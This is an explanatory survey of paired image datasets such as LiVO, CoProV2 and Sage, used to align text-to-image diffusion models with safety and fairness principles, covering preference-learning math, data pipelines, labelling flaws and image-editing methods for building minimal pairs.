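# Paired image datasets that teach text-to-image models to follow a stated principle

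## What is a pair of conforming and violating images?

Text-to-image models such as Stable Diffusion, DALL·E 2 and Qwen-Image produce images from written prompts. Developers train them on very large collections of captioned images from the web, and the models reproduce what the collections contain, including nudity, gore and stereotypes about who is a doctor and who is a nurse. One remedy is to train the models further on examples of what they should and should not draw. Some datasets for this purpose contain two images for each prompt. The conforming image follows a principle, which is a rule stated in plain language such as "nudity is inappropriate", and the violating image breaks it.

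Wang, Yi and colleagues (2024) give the clearest example in *Embedding an Ethical Mind*. They built 86,030 such records to train LiVO (Lightweight Value Optimization), an add-on that lets Stable Diffusion 1.5 take a principle as input alongside the prompt. The records cover five principles, with 58,910 on gender equality and racial equality and the other 27,120 on nudity, bloody scenes and horror.

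### The four parts of a record

| Part | Symbol | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | $x$ | "A portrait of a man as a zombie" |
| Principle | $v$ | "Horror content is inappropriate" |
| Conforming image | $y_w$ | A portrait of a man, with nothing frightening in it |
| Violating image | $y_l$ | A portrait of a man with rotting skin and dead eyes |

Wang and colleagues use this prompt and principle to illustrate how LiVO matches a principle to a prompt. The two image descriptions only complete the example. The subscripts stand for the winner and loser of the comparison.

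Both images are supposed to reflect the meaning of the prompt. That is difficult in this example because a zombie is a horror figure, so the conforming image has to leave out part of what the user asked for. A friendly green cartoon zombie and an ordinary man in a jacket would both conform, but the cartoon zombie would be closer to the request. The ordinary man is more likely in LiVO's set because Wang and colleagues removed the offending words from the prompt before they generated the conforming image.

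### How a diffusion model makes an image

Stable Diffusion is a diffusion model, an image generator that starts from random noise and removes it step by step. Its training runs the other way. The developer takes an existing image $y$, adds random noise $\epsilon$ to it, and has a neural network predict that noise from three inputs: the noisy image $y_t$, the step number $t$ (which fixes how much noise there is) and the prompt $x$. The denoising error is the squared difference between the noise that went in and the network's prediction:

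$$L_\theta(x, y) = \lVert \epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(y_t, t, x) \rVert^2$$

$\theta$ stands for the network's adjustable parameters, which training changes to reduce the average error over many images and amounts of noise. To make a new picture, the program starts with pure noise, then repeatedly predicts the noise and subtracts a little of it. A text encoder turns the prompt into numbers that the network uses in every prediction, so the prompt steers the result. Stable Diffusion works on a compressed version of the image instead of its pixels, but the formula has the same form.

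After training, the denoising error can also be used to measure how likely an image is under the model. If the network predicts the noise in a portrait well, given a prompt, then the model tends to produce similar portraits for that prompt. A high error means that the image is unlikely. This measure is useful because the usual methods for learning from preferences need the probability of an image, which a diffusion model does not give directly.

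### From a label to a training signal

A record in the dataset contains no score, only the information that one image beats the other. The standard way to turn such comparisons into something a model can learn from is the Bradley-Terry model, which goes back to a 1952 paper on paired comparisons. It gives every image a score $r$ and makes the chance of winning depend on the two scores:

$$P(y_w \text{ beats } y_l) = \frac{e^{r(y_w)}}{e^{r(y_w)} + e^{r(y_l)}}$$

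With equal scores the chance is 50%. A lead of 1 gives about 73%, and a lead of 3 about 95%. The chance depends only on the lead, so adding the same amount to both scores doesn't change it.

An older approach trains a separate reward model to supply the scores. Direct preference optimization (DPO), a method from work on language models, instead computes them from the model being trained. The score of an image is $\beta \log (q_\theta / q_r)$, where $q_\theta$ is the probability of the image under the model being trained, $q_r$ is its probability under a reference model (a frozen copy of the original), and $\beta$ is a constant that sets the scale. An image therefore scores well if training has made it more likely. DPO adjusts the parameters until the winners in the dataset have high Bradley-Terry probabilities of winning.

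For a diffusion model, the denoising error can substitute for the missing probability. In an invented example, the reference model has an error of 0.20 on both the zombie and the ordinary man. After some training, the error on the man has fallen to 0.19 and the error on the zombie has risen to 0.22. With $\beta$ at 100, the man scores 1 and the zombie scores −2. The man leads by 3, so the model now gives the label a probability of 95%. LiVO uses a variant of this scheme with a different loss.

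### Why two images instead of one

A developer could also train the model to avoid a collection of zombie pictures, but this may make it worse at candlelit portraits too. Zombie pictures share other features, such as dim light, close-up faces and torn clothes, and nothing in the collection separates the horror from these features.

A pair is meant to prevent this. If both portraits are dim, dimness adds roughly the same amount to both scores and cancels out of the difference between them, so the model gains nothing by avoiding it. The model learns only from what differs between the two images. But if the zombie stands in a cellar and the ordinary man in a sunny garden, the model also learns from the unrelated difference in lighting.

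Meng, Dong and colleagues (2025) built their dataset around this idea in *Beyond the Safety Tax*. They argue that defences that edit an image model's internals damage harmless pictures because concepts are entangled there. They instead train a separate safety module, SafePatch, on what they call strictly aligned counterfactual data. With SafePatch, 7% of the images generated from I2P, a benchmark of risky prompts, were unsafe. The module also leaves the base model unchanged, so this figure does not show how much of the benefit comes from aligning the pairs.

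Wang and colleagues come closer to a test, although they compare LiVO with training on conforming images alone, not on forbidden images alone. On nudity prompts, a classifier flagged 91% of the images from the original Stable Diffusion, 68% after training on conforming images, and 12% with LiVO. For horror the figures were 77%, 10% and 1%. Conforming images alone therefore achieved most of the reduction for horror but little of it for nudity. LiVO's images also moved further from the original model's output, with an FID (a distance between two sets of images) of 46 against 30. The results favour pairs but don't settle the question, because LiVO also uses its own loss.

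### How these sets differ from general preference data

Much larger sets of image preference pairs existed before LiVO, but their labels are less specific. In *Better Aligning Text-to-Image Models with Human Preference*, Wu, Sun and colleagues (2023) gathered 25,205 choices from a chat server where users generated pictures with Stable Diffusion. A user typed a prompt, received up to four images and sent one back for refinement. The dataset labels that image as preferred, whatever the user's reason for choosing it. People who tried to predict these choices were right 42% of the time, compared with 26% for random guessing.

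*Human Preference Score v2* (Wu, Hao and colleagues, 2023) introduced the successor dataset, which contains 798,090 comparisons over 433,760 images, ranked by contract workers. According to the paper, the rankings reflect both how well an image matches the prompt and how attractive it is, and the two can conflict. Agreement between annotators ranged from 62% to 93%, depending on which two models had made the images. A scoring model trained on such data, like HPS v2, predicts which image people will like, but it cannot distinguish an image they disliked for its gore from one they disliked for its badly drawn hands.

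Wu, Huang and Wei (2024) partly separated the reasons in *Multimodal Large Language Model is a Human-Aligned Annotator for Text-to-Image Generation*. They had GPT-4 Vision rate each image on prompt-following, aesthetics, fidelity and harmlessness, but averaged the four ratings for training. A harmful image rated 5 on the first three aspects and 1 on harmlessness averages 4, so it is preferred to an image rated 3, 3, 3 and 5, which averages 3.5.

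General datasets also contain few violations to learn from. The chat-server dataset excludes images that an automatic detector marked as not safe for work, and Wu, Huang and Wei dropped prompts that scored too high on a similar detector. This filtering makes sense for a dataset about quality, but a dataset like LiVO's has to keep the violating images because every comparison includes one.

### Why the principle belongs in the record

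Which image in a pair conforms depends on the stated principle. For example, one portrait might show a pale zombie with no blood on him, and the other a cheerful cook holding up a bleeding thumb. The cook is the conforming image under "horror is inappropriate", but the zombie is the conforming image under "bloody scenes are inappropriate". No single score per image can fit both labels, so the score has to depend on the principle as well as on the prompt and the image. A dataset that omitted the principle would contain contradictory labels.

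In LiVO the principle is also an input to the model. A second text encoder, the only part that Wang and colleagues train, turns the principle into numbers, which join those of the prompt before generation begins. This encoder learns to respond to the wording stored with each pair. When a user types a new prompt, a separate component searches a list for a relevant principle and adds one only if it finds a match. Each record carries exactly one principle, although an image of a blood-soaked zombie breaks two. Wang and colleagues leave support for several principles at once to future work.

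### Can the prompt simply include the principle?

Wang and colleagues found that putting the principle in the prompt of Stable Diffusion 1.5 did little to make its images conform, although chatbots can often improve an answer when the prompt reminds them of a rule. There would be much less need for pairs if such reminders worked for image models. The social bias score fell a little, from 44.1 to 39.1, where lower is better. The toxicity score, which reflects the worst of several images for each prompt, rose from 82.1 to 87.0. With LiVO, the two scores were 26.0 and 24.2. The instruction barely changed the pictures for the toxicity prompts, since the FID between images made with and without it was only 3.4.

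Wang and colleagues blame the small text encoder. *Value-Aligned Prompt Moderation via Zero-Shot Agentic Rewriting for Safe Image Generation* (2025) offers a related explanation, that image models cannot represent prohibition and that the prompt "naked running is forbidden" may still produce an explicit picture. On this view, a sentence about horror does little more than add the word "horror" to the prompt.

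Models newer than Stable Diffusion 1.5, such as Qwen-Image and FLUX.2, process the prompt with a full language or vision-language model. If encoder size were the whole problem, they should cope better, but they still produce unsafe images on request. Alibaba AAIG's *InGuard* (2026) ran prompts derived from real pornographic images through five recent open models, and a judge model flagged between 31% and 77% of the results. Those prompts contained no principle, so the figures show only that one is still needed.

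Two benchmarks test the simpler skill of leaving something out. *T2I Models Rarely Invert Negation but Often Fail to Suppress Negated Concepts* (Gautam, Bharati and colleagues, 2026) compares images for prompts such as "a desk without a lamp" with images for the positive version. Its index is the drop in the measured presence of the lamp, so 1 would mean complete removal and 0 no effect. FLUX.2, Qwen-Image-2512 and Stable Diffusion 3.5 all scored below 0.04, while GPT-Image-1.5 and Gemini-2.5-Flash-Image reached about 0.09. These scores somewhat overstate the failure, because the automatic detectors rated the object's presence at only about 0.64 on average even when the prompt asked for it.

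*NegT2IBench* (Elfatairy, Bravo and colleagues, 2026) required every named object to appear, so that a model could not satisfy "a non-red cup" by omitting the cup. Nine of eleven models did worse on a single negated statement than on a single positive one. For colour, accuracy fell from 85% to 31%. In 41.5% of the failed statements, the image showed what the prompt had ruled out. Giving Stable Diffusion 1.5 a text encoder built to handle negation raised its accuracy only from 14.5% to 14.9%, which suggests that a better encoder is not enough.

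Following a principle requires more of a model than following a negated description, because the model has to work out what the general rule means for each prompt. In *Aligned but Stereotypical?*, Park, An and colleagues (2025) tested this for fairness on Qwen-Image and SANA 1.5. Both models have a system prompt, a built-in instruction that tells their language model how to interpret the user's words. Putting a fixed fairness instruction there slightly increased bias, from 0.859 to 0.880 for Qwen-Image and from 0.857 to 0.872 for SANA 1.5, on a scale from 0 to 1. When the language model instead looked for stereotypes that each prompt might invite and wrote a new instruction for it, bias fell to 0.804 and 0.746 respectively. This suggests that current models do respond to instructions, at least once a language model has worked out what the principle requires in the particular case. The remaining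 bias is large, and the study tested only fairness, so it is unclear how the same models would handle a standing rule against nudity or horror.

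## How have the prompts and images been produced at scale?

A text-to-image model can generate thousands of images without supervision, so the hard part of building these datasets is finding the right prompts. A useful prompt makes the model draw something that breaks the principle, and has a harmless counterpart that asks for nearly the same scene. For nudity, blood and horror, Wang and colleagues took prompts from the web and cleaned them by hand. For CoProV2, a set with more varied prompts, a language model wrote both the harmful and harmless versions.

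### LiVO's concepts, scenarios and samples

Wang and colleagues organised LiVO's data in three levels. A concept is a word or phrase that tends to lead to a violation, such as "doctor", "dishonest", "blood" or "zombie". A scenario is a prompt that puts the concept into a scene a model can draw, such as "a person with a bloody face". A sample is one complete record. The researchers gathered 2,837 concepts from the web and ChatGPT, with one prompt for each, and used 1,432 prompts for training and the other 1,405 for evaluation.

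The training data divide as follows:

| Category | Principle | Prompts | Images | Samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careers | Gender equality or racial equality | 284 | 56,100 | 32,310 |
| Positive words | Gender equality or racial equality | 148 | 29,600 | 15,900 |
| Negative words | Gender equality or racial equality | 96 | 19,200 | 10,700 |
| Nudity | Nudity is inappropriate | 331 | 19,860 | 9,930 |
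| Blood | Bloody scenes are inappropriate | 296 | 17,660 | 8,880 |
| Horror | Horror is inappropriate | 277 | 16,620 | 8,310 |
| Total | | 1,432 | 159,040 | 86,030 |

The prompts in the three bias categories follow the template "A photo of a {concept} person". The labels in these categories depend on how often each gender or race appears across many images, not on what a single image contains. Some samples share a violating image, so the number of samples is more than half the number of images.

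The toxicity half contains 27,120 samples but only 904 prompts. That is exactly 30 pairs per prompt in each of the three categories, so most of the volume comes from drawing the same request again and again. The repetition gives the model many different pictures of, say, a zombie at a computer, but it adds no new kinds of request. (The image count for blood is 100 short of two per sample. Wang and colleagues do not explain the gap, which may be a slip in the table.)

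### From a crawled prompt to a pair

Wang and colleagues took the toxic prompts from the web so that they would resemble real use. One was for a screaming Viking warrior, bloody and injured, with a bloody axe in a forest. They gave such prompts unchanged to the original Stable Diffusion and labelled the resulting images as violating.

For the conforming images, they deleted the toxic words by hand and generated new pictures from the remaining text. Without "bloody" and "injured", the Viking prompt still describes a screaming warrior with an axe in a forest, so the two images can be quite similar. Deletion works less well for another prompt, "life-like zombie gamer with headphones at a PC", because the zombie is the subject of the picture.

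A model that has learned from many pictures of Viking battles may add the blood even after the word is deleted from the prompt. Wang and colleagues therefore also used negative guidance, which steers the image away from a named concept during generation. At each denoising step, the network makes an extra noise prediction for a text that names the unwanted concept, and the program shifts the result away from that prediction. The version they chose comes from Safe Latent Diffusion, an earlier safety method that works only for concepts on a list fixed in advance.

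The finished sample contains the crawled prompt rather than the cleaned one, so the model learns to prefer the clean warrior even when the prompt asks for a bloody one. With the cleaned prompt, it would learn only that a harmless request should get a harmless picture.

### Did anyone look at the violating images?

Wang and colleagues describe the labelling in two ways. In the main text, they label an image as violating "if it contains any toxic information", which suggests that a person or a classifier inspected it. In the appendix, they directly label the images generated from the crawled prompts as violating and report no check of each image. They say only that such prompts "empirically could guide" models towards harmful images.

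The appendix is probably more accurate. It is more detailed and fits the numbers, because throwing out the failures would have left uneven totals unless someone replaced each one. The main text also loosely calls the method for producing the conforming images "image editing", while the appendix describes generating a new picture from a new prompt.

If no one checked the images, some of the supposedly violating ones are harmless. The evaluation gives a rough idea of how many, because its toxic prompts are ChatGPT's variations on the training prompts. A judge model flagged 64% of the original Stable Diffusion's images for blood, in addition to the 91% for nudity and 77% for horror mentioned earlier. At the same rates, it would not flag about 5,900 (22%) of the 27,120 violating images in the training set. The number of harmless images could be lower, since ChatGPT may have toned the prompts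 down and the judge model may have missed some violations.

Both pictures in such a pair might show a warrior without blood, and one of them would still be labeled "violating". The model then learns to avoid whatever else distinguishes that picture, perhaps a darker forest. Wang and colleagues also give no figure for the opposite error, a conforming image that contains blood.

### How CoProV2 was built

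Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024) aimed to cover far more kinds of harm with *AlignGuard*, a method that trains Stable Diffusion to answer a harmful prompt with a similar but harmless picture. They started with CoPro, a collection of prompts from *Latent Guard* (2024), which introduced a filter that blocks prompts before an image is generated. CoPro contains 226,104 safe and unsafe prompts covering 723 harmful concepts. Liu and colleagues report 56,526 prompts, exactly a quarter of that number, probably because they counted only one of several versions of each prompt.

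CoPro's prompts had a weakness that doesn't matter much for a text filter but does for image pairs. They often led to harmless pictures. Automatic detectors flagged only 23% of the images, compared with 36% for the human-written prompts of I2P. Liu and colleagues blamed the language model that had written CoPro, so they kept the concepts and replaced the prompts. They proceeded in five steps:

1. They took over the 723 concepts, which fall into seven categories: hate, harassment, violence, self-harm, sexual content, shocking content and illegal activity.
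2. They had Mistral-Nemo-Instruct, an open language model, write unsafe captions for each concept, ten at a time.
3. They had a language model rewrite each unsafe caption as a safe one.
4. They generated one image from each caption with the model that they wanted to align.
5. They labelled the image from the safe caption as preferred.

This produced 23,690 pairs of captions, about 33 per concept, with 15,690 for training and 8,000 for testing. Liu and colleagues aligned three models: Stable Diffusion 1.5, Stable Diffusion 2.1 and SDXL. Each model learned from images it had generated, so they ran the same captions through all three.

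Each CoProV2 record has two prompts and two images, with a category in place of a written principle. Liu and colleagues train a separate add-on for each of the seven categories, then merge them. They use every image pair twice, marking the safe image as preferred both times. Training on the pair with the unsafe prompt teaches the model to leave out the harm, and training on it with the safe prompt keeps the model following ordinary prompts.

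### What the language model had to write

The supplement to *AlignGuard* contains the full instructions given to the language model. An unsafe caption must be a single grammatical sentence of at most 15 words, include the concept word exactly as given, and be offensive, violent or sexual. If the word also has a harmless meaning, the model must use the offensive one. The instructions also include sample captions. For "gun", a caption about a gun near a puddle of blood is listed as good, and one about cheerful children with toy guns as bad.

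Another of the good captions describes a silver gun gleaming on a table in a moonlit room. The scene isn't violent, yet a picture of it would count as violating. Liu and colleagues themselves write that an image of a kitchen with knives is safe and that only a scene of someone using the knife to harass a person is unsafe. A model trained on many captions like the moonlit gun may learn to avoid the object instead of the violence.

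The instructions for the safe captions create a different problem. Liu and colleagues want the two captions to differ as little as possible, but the instructions, reused from *Latent Guard*, call for "a very positive statement" and allow the opposite of the original as long as it is positive enough. One of their unsafe prompts describes angry workers fighting the police in the street. A minimal rewrite would have the workers stand in front of the police with placards, while a very positive one might have workers and officers dancing together at a street party in the sunshine. That second pair would also teach the model to prefer sunshine to grey skies.

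There is some indirect evidence that AlignGuard's training pairs differed in more than safety. In a small study, 23 volunteers found that AlignGuard's images matched harmless prompts slightly better than those of the original Stable Diffusion 1.5. Liu and colleagues attribute this to the safe training images, which they say typically include "visually pleasing effects".

### How many of CoProV2's violating images violate anything?

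Liu and colleagues describe no manual or automatic step for removing failed pairs. They assume that each unsafe caption produced an unsafe image and each safe caption produced a safe one. Their detectors flagged only 51% of the images that the original Stable Diffusion 1.5 generated from the unsafe captions in the test set. If the training captions are similar, up to half of the pairs may contain no violation.

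Those detectors could also be missing many violations. *Personalized Safety Alignment for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Lei, Bai and colleagues, 2025) used a vision-language model as the judge, and it flagged 86% of the images for CoProV2's unsafe prompts. However, this judge seems oversensitive, because it also flagged 12.5% of the images for captions from COCO, a collection of everyday photographs, compared with 6% for Liu and colleagues' detectors. The share of real violations in CoProV2 probably lies between 51% and 86%, which is a wide range given that the dataset's labels depend on it.

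The two pipelines compare as follows:

| | LiVO, toxicity half | CoProV2 |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the prompts | People's prompts, crawled from the web | Mistral-Nemo-Instruct, from a list of 723 concepts |
| Source of the violating image | Stable Diffusion 1.5 with the crawled prompt | The model to be aligned, with the unsafe caption |
| Source of the conforming image | Stable Diffusion 1.5 with the toxic words deleted by hand, plus negative guidance | The model to be aligned, with a safe caption from a language model |
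| Who labels | Nobody looks at each image, according to the appendix; the prompt decides | Nobody looks at each image; the caption decides |
| What the makers report checking | Nothing for single images | The share of flagged images for the set as a whole, but not single pairs |
| Training pairs | 27,120 from 904 prompts | 15,690 from 15,690 pairs of captions |

CoProV2 has 23,690 caption pairs, including those for testing, or 47,380 captions in total. Lei and colleagues list 7 categories and 723 concepts for it, but they give the number of pairs as the number of prompts.

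### Crawled prompts or written ones?

Crawled prompts are closer to what users type, with fragments and camera jargon, as in "zombies falling down a tower, 4k". CoProV2's captions are short, tidy sentences that always contain the harmful word, which a user trying to get around a filter would leave out. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that real users' prompts differ from theirs in format and content, so they also test on I2P and a second set of human prompts.

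Realistic prompts don't always produce unsafe images, though. People wrote the prompts in I2P, but *SafeText* (2025) reports that many of them are safe. Liu and colleagues' detectors flagged 36% of the images for I2P and 43% for CoProV2, so CoProV2's written captions produced violations slightly more often. *SafeText* runs a safety classifier over the prompts before training and keeps only those on which the classifier agrees with the label. This removes prompts that are harmless as text, but not violent prompts that happen to produce harmless images.

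Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) collected 6,432 effective risky prompts for *T2I-RiskyPrompt* and annotated each with its category and a detailed reason why it is risky. They built the collection for testing, not training, but these reasons are close to what LiVO calls principles, and a developer could reuse them as principles when generating pairs.

Prompts written by a language model tend to cover more subjects than prompts crawled from the web. LiVO's 904 crawled toxic prompts deal with three kinds of content, while CoProV2 has generated captions for 723 concepts. Crawling also yields only what people have posted, so some subjects run out quickly, whereas a language model could write dozens more prompts in seconds. *Safe Image Generation via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) included 200 I2P prompts from each of seven categories in its training data. Its test set was meant to have another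 100 from each, but only 47 were left for hate.

A written set is still limited by its list of concepts, though this may be less serious than it sounds, since AlignGuard also reduced harmful images for 200 concepts that were not on the list. The style of the captions could be the greater limitation, because a longer list would still produce 15-word sentences that state the harmful term explicitly.

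Prompts can come from sources other than prompt websites and language models. *A Systematic Review of Open Datasets Used in Text-to-Image (T2I) Gen AI* (2025) also lists a crowdsourced challenge in which participants submit prompts that make current models produce harmful or biased images. For *SafeText*, a captioning model described 1,000 sexual images, and the descriptions served as test prompts. Captions like these describe existing images, so their content is realistic even though no user wrote them.

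The time required matters most for the safe half of the pair. Deleting words by hand is manageable for LiVO's 904 prompts, which would take 15 hours at one minute each. At the same rate, CoProV2's 23,690 captions would take 395 hours, or about ten working weeks, and the toxic words often can't simply be deleted from a full sentence.

A language model can rewrite prompts at very little cost, and an automatic check can catch many of its mistakes. In *PromptSafe* (2025), GPT-4o rewrote harmful prompts as safe ones. A rewrite stayed in the data only if it was close enough in meaning to the original and the image that Stable Diffusion 1.4 made from it passed a safety checker. The comparison of meaning would probably have removed the street party from the example above. Neither check tests the harmful prompt, so a similar one would still be needed to confirm that the violating image contains a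 violation.

*PromptSafe* uses these prompts without storing image pairs for training. It argues that image pairs are expensive and make a method less able to handle new kinds of harm, whereas text is easy to extend. Text-only data suits its approach, which tunes a short addition to the prompt and leaves the generator unchanged. For a developer who does want image pairs, the most sensible plan is probably to combine crawled prompts for realism with written ones for categories with few examples, and to check both images automatically before adding a pair to the set.

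### Sage and the use of newer generators

Lei and colleagues extended CoProV2's method to build the Sage dataset. The language model Qwen2.5-7B expanded ten categories of harm into 810 concepts, and a language model wrote an unsafe prompt and a safe rewrite for each concept. Sage has 44,100 preference pairs, with images of 1024 by 1024 pixels, compared with 512 by 512 in CoProV2.

The larger change concerns the label. Sage has no general rule about which image is better. It has 1,000 simulated users, each with a list of banned and allowed concepts. Lei and colleagues sampled attributes such as age, religion and mental health for each user and had GPT-4.1-mini infer what that person would accept. The label then follows from three rules:

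- If the prompt is the safe one, the safe image wins for everybody.
- If the prompt is the unsafe one and the user bans the concept, the safe image wins.
- If the prompt is the unsafe one and the user allows the concept, the harmful image wins.

A pair of images can therefore have opposite labels for two users, just as a pair can under two of LiVO's principles. The user profile has the same role as the written principle in LiVO, and the model receives it as an extra input. Lei and colleagues apply this only to seven categories they consider subjective, such as violence and sexuality. They leave out illegal content, copyright infringement and political content, which they think a model should suppress for everyone. A language model guessed the preferences of invented people, so the dataset may reproduce stereotypes, for example about what religious users find offensive.

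Sage has more detailed images than CoProV2, but Lei and colleagues still trained and tested on Stable Diffusion 1.5 and SDXL. Safety research has been slow to adopt newer generators. *SPOT* (Lee, Yoon and Kang, 2026) used CoProV2 as a test set and compared safety methods on Stable Diffusion 1.5, Stable Diffusion 2.1 and SDXL, all released by 2023.

*SafeEditor* (2025) is closer to current practice. It reused 27,253 prompts from existing collections, about four fifths of them unsafe, and generated one image for each with Stable Diffusion 3.5. The images are source material for training a separate model that edits unsafe pictures after generation, so the set serves a different purpose from LiVO's. It also sorts its unsafe prompts into six categories instead of matching them with written principles. Still, it shows that a developer who already has the prompts can regenerate the images with little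 effort.

The training method determines whether the old images can be kept instead. Standard DPO for diffusion models adds fresh noise to each stored image, so it can use images from any source. *Offline Preference Optimization for Rectified Flow with Noise-Tracked Pairs* (2026), by contrast, needs a record of the noise used to generate each image, and pairs from the generator FLUX could not be used to fine-tune Stable Diffusion 3 Medium. Even when the method can use old images, they are a poor choice for training a better generator, because they would pull it towards the look of Stable Diffusion 1.5.

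*ContraSafe-VL* (2026) takes its images from existing collections instead of generating them. It contains 10,115 pairs of one safe and one unsafe image with the same text. The text is a question about the image, because the dataset is for training models that answer questions about images in words. Training an image generator on it would require new prompts, and two images from different sources are likely to differ in much more than their safety.

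Reinforcement learning doesn't need stored images. The model draws new pictures during training and a judge model scores each one, so the training data in *Safe Image Generation via Reinforcement Learning* consist of 2,800 prompts, half of them harmful and half ordinary captions. Such a dataset doesn't become outdated when a new generator appears. However, the scoring has to run throughout training, so an error in the judge model affects every picture, and there is no fixed set of pairs to inspect beforehand.

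## How can two images be made to differ only in the violation?

Suppose the violating image shows a man with blood running down his face, turned to the left in a dark alley, and the conforming image shows him with a clean face, looking straight ahead in a bright kitchen. A person who knows the principle "bloody scenes are inappropriate" can tell that the blood is why the conforming image was preferred, but the training program receives only the label, which would be just as correct if the principle forbade profiles or dark alleys.

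### Random and systematic differences

An unrelated difference like this does little damage in a single pair, but a lot when it recurs across a whole dataset. In a dataset of 100 pairs of bloody and clean faces, brightness is useless for predicting the labels if the clean face has the brighter background in 50 pairs and the darker one in the other 50. If the clean face has the brighter background in 90 pairs, a model can get 90 labels right by picking the brighter image and ignoring the blood.

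The Bradley-Terry model shows how much brightness alone can lower the training loss. With brightness as the only clue, the best fit gives the brighter image a score lead of $\log(0.9/0.1)$, or about 2.2. The average loss, $-\log P(y_w \text{ beats } y_l)$, then falls from 0.69, the value for random guessing, to 0.33. The model can therefore achieve more than half of the possible improvement without learning anything about blood.

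Random differences between paired images are also a problem, because the model needs more pairs to learn which feature matters. *Di3PO* (2026) aims for minimal pairs, such as an image with garbled lettering and an otherwise identical image with correct lettering, so that tuning needs fewer examples. Systematic differences are worse because adding pairs doesn't remove them. They are also hard to avoid, because most pipelines give special treatment only to the conforming image.

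### New words, the same seed and negative guidance

The easiest way to make a counterpart is to change the prompt. The developer generates the image with the bloody face, replaces "a bloody face" with "a clean face" in the prompt and generates again. LiVO's and CoProV2's conforming images also come from changed prompts. This procedure doesn't tie the new image to the old one, so the man, his pose and the alley can all change.

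Using the same random seed for both images helps somewhat. The seed fixes the starting noise, and two similar prompts with the same seed often produce similar compositions. But the prompt also influences every denoising step, so a changed word slightly alters the first prediction, the next step begins from a slightly different image, and the difference can grow. The new words also have their own associations. "Clean face" may produce the soft light and smile of a skincare advertisement, and the same unintended difference would then appear in pair after pair.

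Negative guidance can do without new words. In its common form, the program replaces the usual noise prediction with

$$\hat\epsilon = \epsilon_n + s\,(\epsilon_p - \epsilon_n)$$

where $\epsilon_p$ is the prediction for the prompt, $\epsilon_n$ is the prediction for the unwanted concept, and $s$ is a number above 1. At $s = 1$ the formula returns the ordinary prediction, and a larger $s$ pushes the image further from the concept. The trouble is that $\epsilon_n$ reflects everything the model associates with the word "blood", which may include the colour red and night scenes. Steering away from it could turn a red scarf grey and light up the alley. With its own starting noise, the image is also no closer to its partner than one from a reworded prompt.

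### Direct Unlearning Optimization

Direct Unlearning Optimization (DUO), a method from 2024, uses preference pairs to make a diffusion model forget a concept such as nudity. For example, it pairs an image of a naked woman in a forest with one of the same woman clothed in the same forest, so that the model doesn't also forget women or forests.

DUO reports that replacing words in the prompt often changed unrelated attributes too. It therefore makes the conforming image from the violating one with SDEdit, which adds some noise to an image and denoises it under a different prompt. If the violating image shows a nude woman among trees, for example, the partly noised version still contains the trees and her posture, so the model builds on them, while the new prompt and negative guidance keep it from restoring the nudity.

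Patel, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Enabling Preference-driven Unlearning in Few-step Distilled Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, used the same kind of pairs for distilled models, which need 2 to 8 denoising steps where ordinary models need 50 to 100. They trained with five preference methods on the same fixed set of SDEdit pairs, so differences between the methods don't come from the data. On a distilled version of the generator DreamShaper, a detector counted 3,120 exposed body parts in images generated from six sets of test prompts before training, and 301 after training with DUO. DUO also changed the images for harmless prompts less than any of the eleven other methods did, with an LPIPS (a measure of the visible difference between two images) of 0.054, compared with 0.077 to 0.413 for the others.

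The results were worse for celebrities. Patel and colleagues tried to make the same model forget Angelina Jolie. With DUO, a detector recognised her in 0% of her images, down from 61%, but the share for other celebrities also fell, from 68% to 26%. Their own method, CePU, used the same pairs and kept the share for other celebrities at 55%. Closely matched pairs are evidently not enough to confine the change to the target, and the training loss matters too. The comparison is somewhat unfair to DUO, whose loss assumes an ordinary model with many denoising steps.

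### How much noise should SDEdit add?

SDEdit has one critical setting, the amount of noise. The noisy image is a weighted sum of the original image $y$ and random noise $\epsilon$:

$$y_t = \sqrt{\alpha_t}\,y + \sqrt{1-\alpha_t}\,\epsilon$$

The number $\alpha_t$ falls from 1 towards 0 as the noise increases. Three invented settings show the trade-off for the bloody face:

| $\alpha_t$ | Weight of the image | Weight of the noise | Likely result under the prompt "a clean face" |
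|---|---|---|---|
| 0.81 | 0.90 | 0.44 | The man and the alley survive, and so does most of the blood |
| 0.16 | 0.40 | 0.92 | The pose and the layout survive, and the model redraws the face without blood |
| 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.99 | The face is clean, but probably belongs to another man in another place |

Noise erases fine detail first, because large shapes cover many pixels and the random errors partly average out. A low noise setting is therefore enough to remove a few drops of blood. Removing the blood from a soaked shirt takes more noise because the red area is large, and that much noise may also erase the man's features. A developer who uses the same setting for every prompt will get some pairs in which both images contain blood, and others in which the two men look little alike.

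Software usually expresses the setting as an edit strength $\tau$ between 0 and 1. If generation takes 50 steps and the strength is 0.6, the program adds enough noise to leave 30 denoising steps, then runs them. The pair takes 80 steps, 50 for the violating image and 30 for its counterpart, instead of the 100 needed to generate two images separately.

Patel and colleagues chose a strength in the middle of the range and found that varying it barely affected the number of nudity detections or how much harmless images changed. This suggests that the exact setting matters less than it appears to from the table, at least for nudity. But the test measured only those two outcomes, so it would not detect a mild preference for softer light that the model had learned from the pairs.

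In an early test of SDEdit, *UniTune* (2022) compared it with a slower method that first fine-tunes the model on the image being edited. Over 93 edits, 29 raters scored SDEdit 3.54 for fidelity to the original and 3.89 for matching the text, compared with 3.87 and 4.21 for UniTune. The raters judged the best image that each method had produced, so a pipeline that keeps every first attempt would do worse. SDEdit was weakest on edits that rearranged the picture, such as moving an object. Wiping blood off a face doesn't require rearranging the picture, but removing a corpse from a room might.

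### Repainting a region and editing by instruction

Masked repainting limits the change to one part of the image. In a bloody image of a man in an alley, for example, the developer marks the bloody area by hand or with a detector, and the program regenerates only that area using a prompt that doesn't mention blood. At each denoising step, the program restores the original content everywhere else, so the alley and the man's jacket stay the same.

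Repainting only a masked region gives the tightest control when the violation has a clear outline. It is less useful when the violation affects the rest of the scene. If the mask covers only an injured man's face, the edited image still shows blood on the pavement and a passer-by staring in horror at a man who now looks healthy. For nudity, the mask covers most of the body, and the model has to generate clothes that fit the pose and the light. A visible seam around the mask would also appear only in the conforming images, adding a systematic difference unrelated to the violation.

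Instruction-based editors need no mask, only an image and a request such as "remove the blood from the man's face". For *SafetyPairs*, Helbling, Palaskar and colleagues (2025) used one such editor, Flux Kontext, to make 1,510 pairs of unsafe and safe images. They built the set to test and train safety classifiers, but the images in each pair, like those in LiVO's, must differ only in what the policy forbids.

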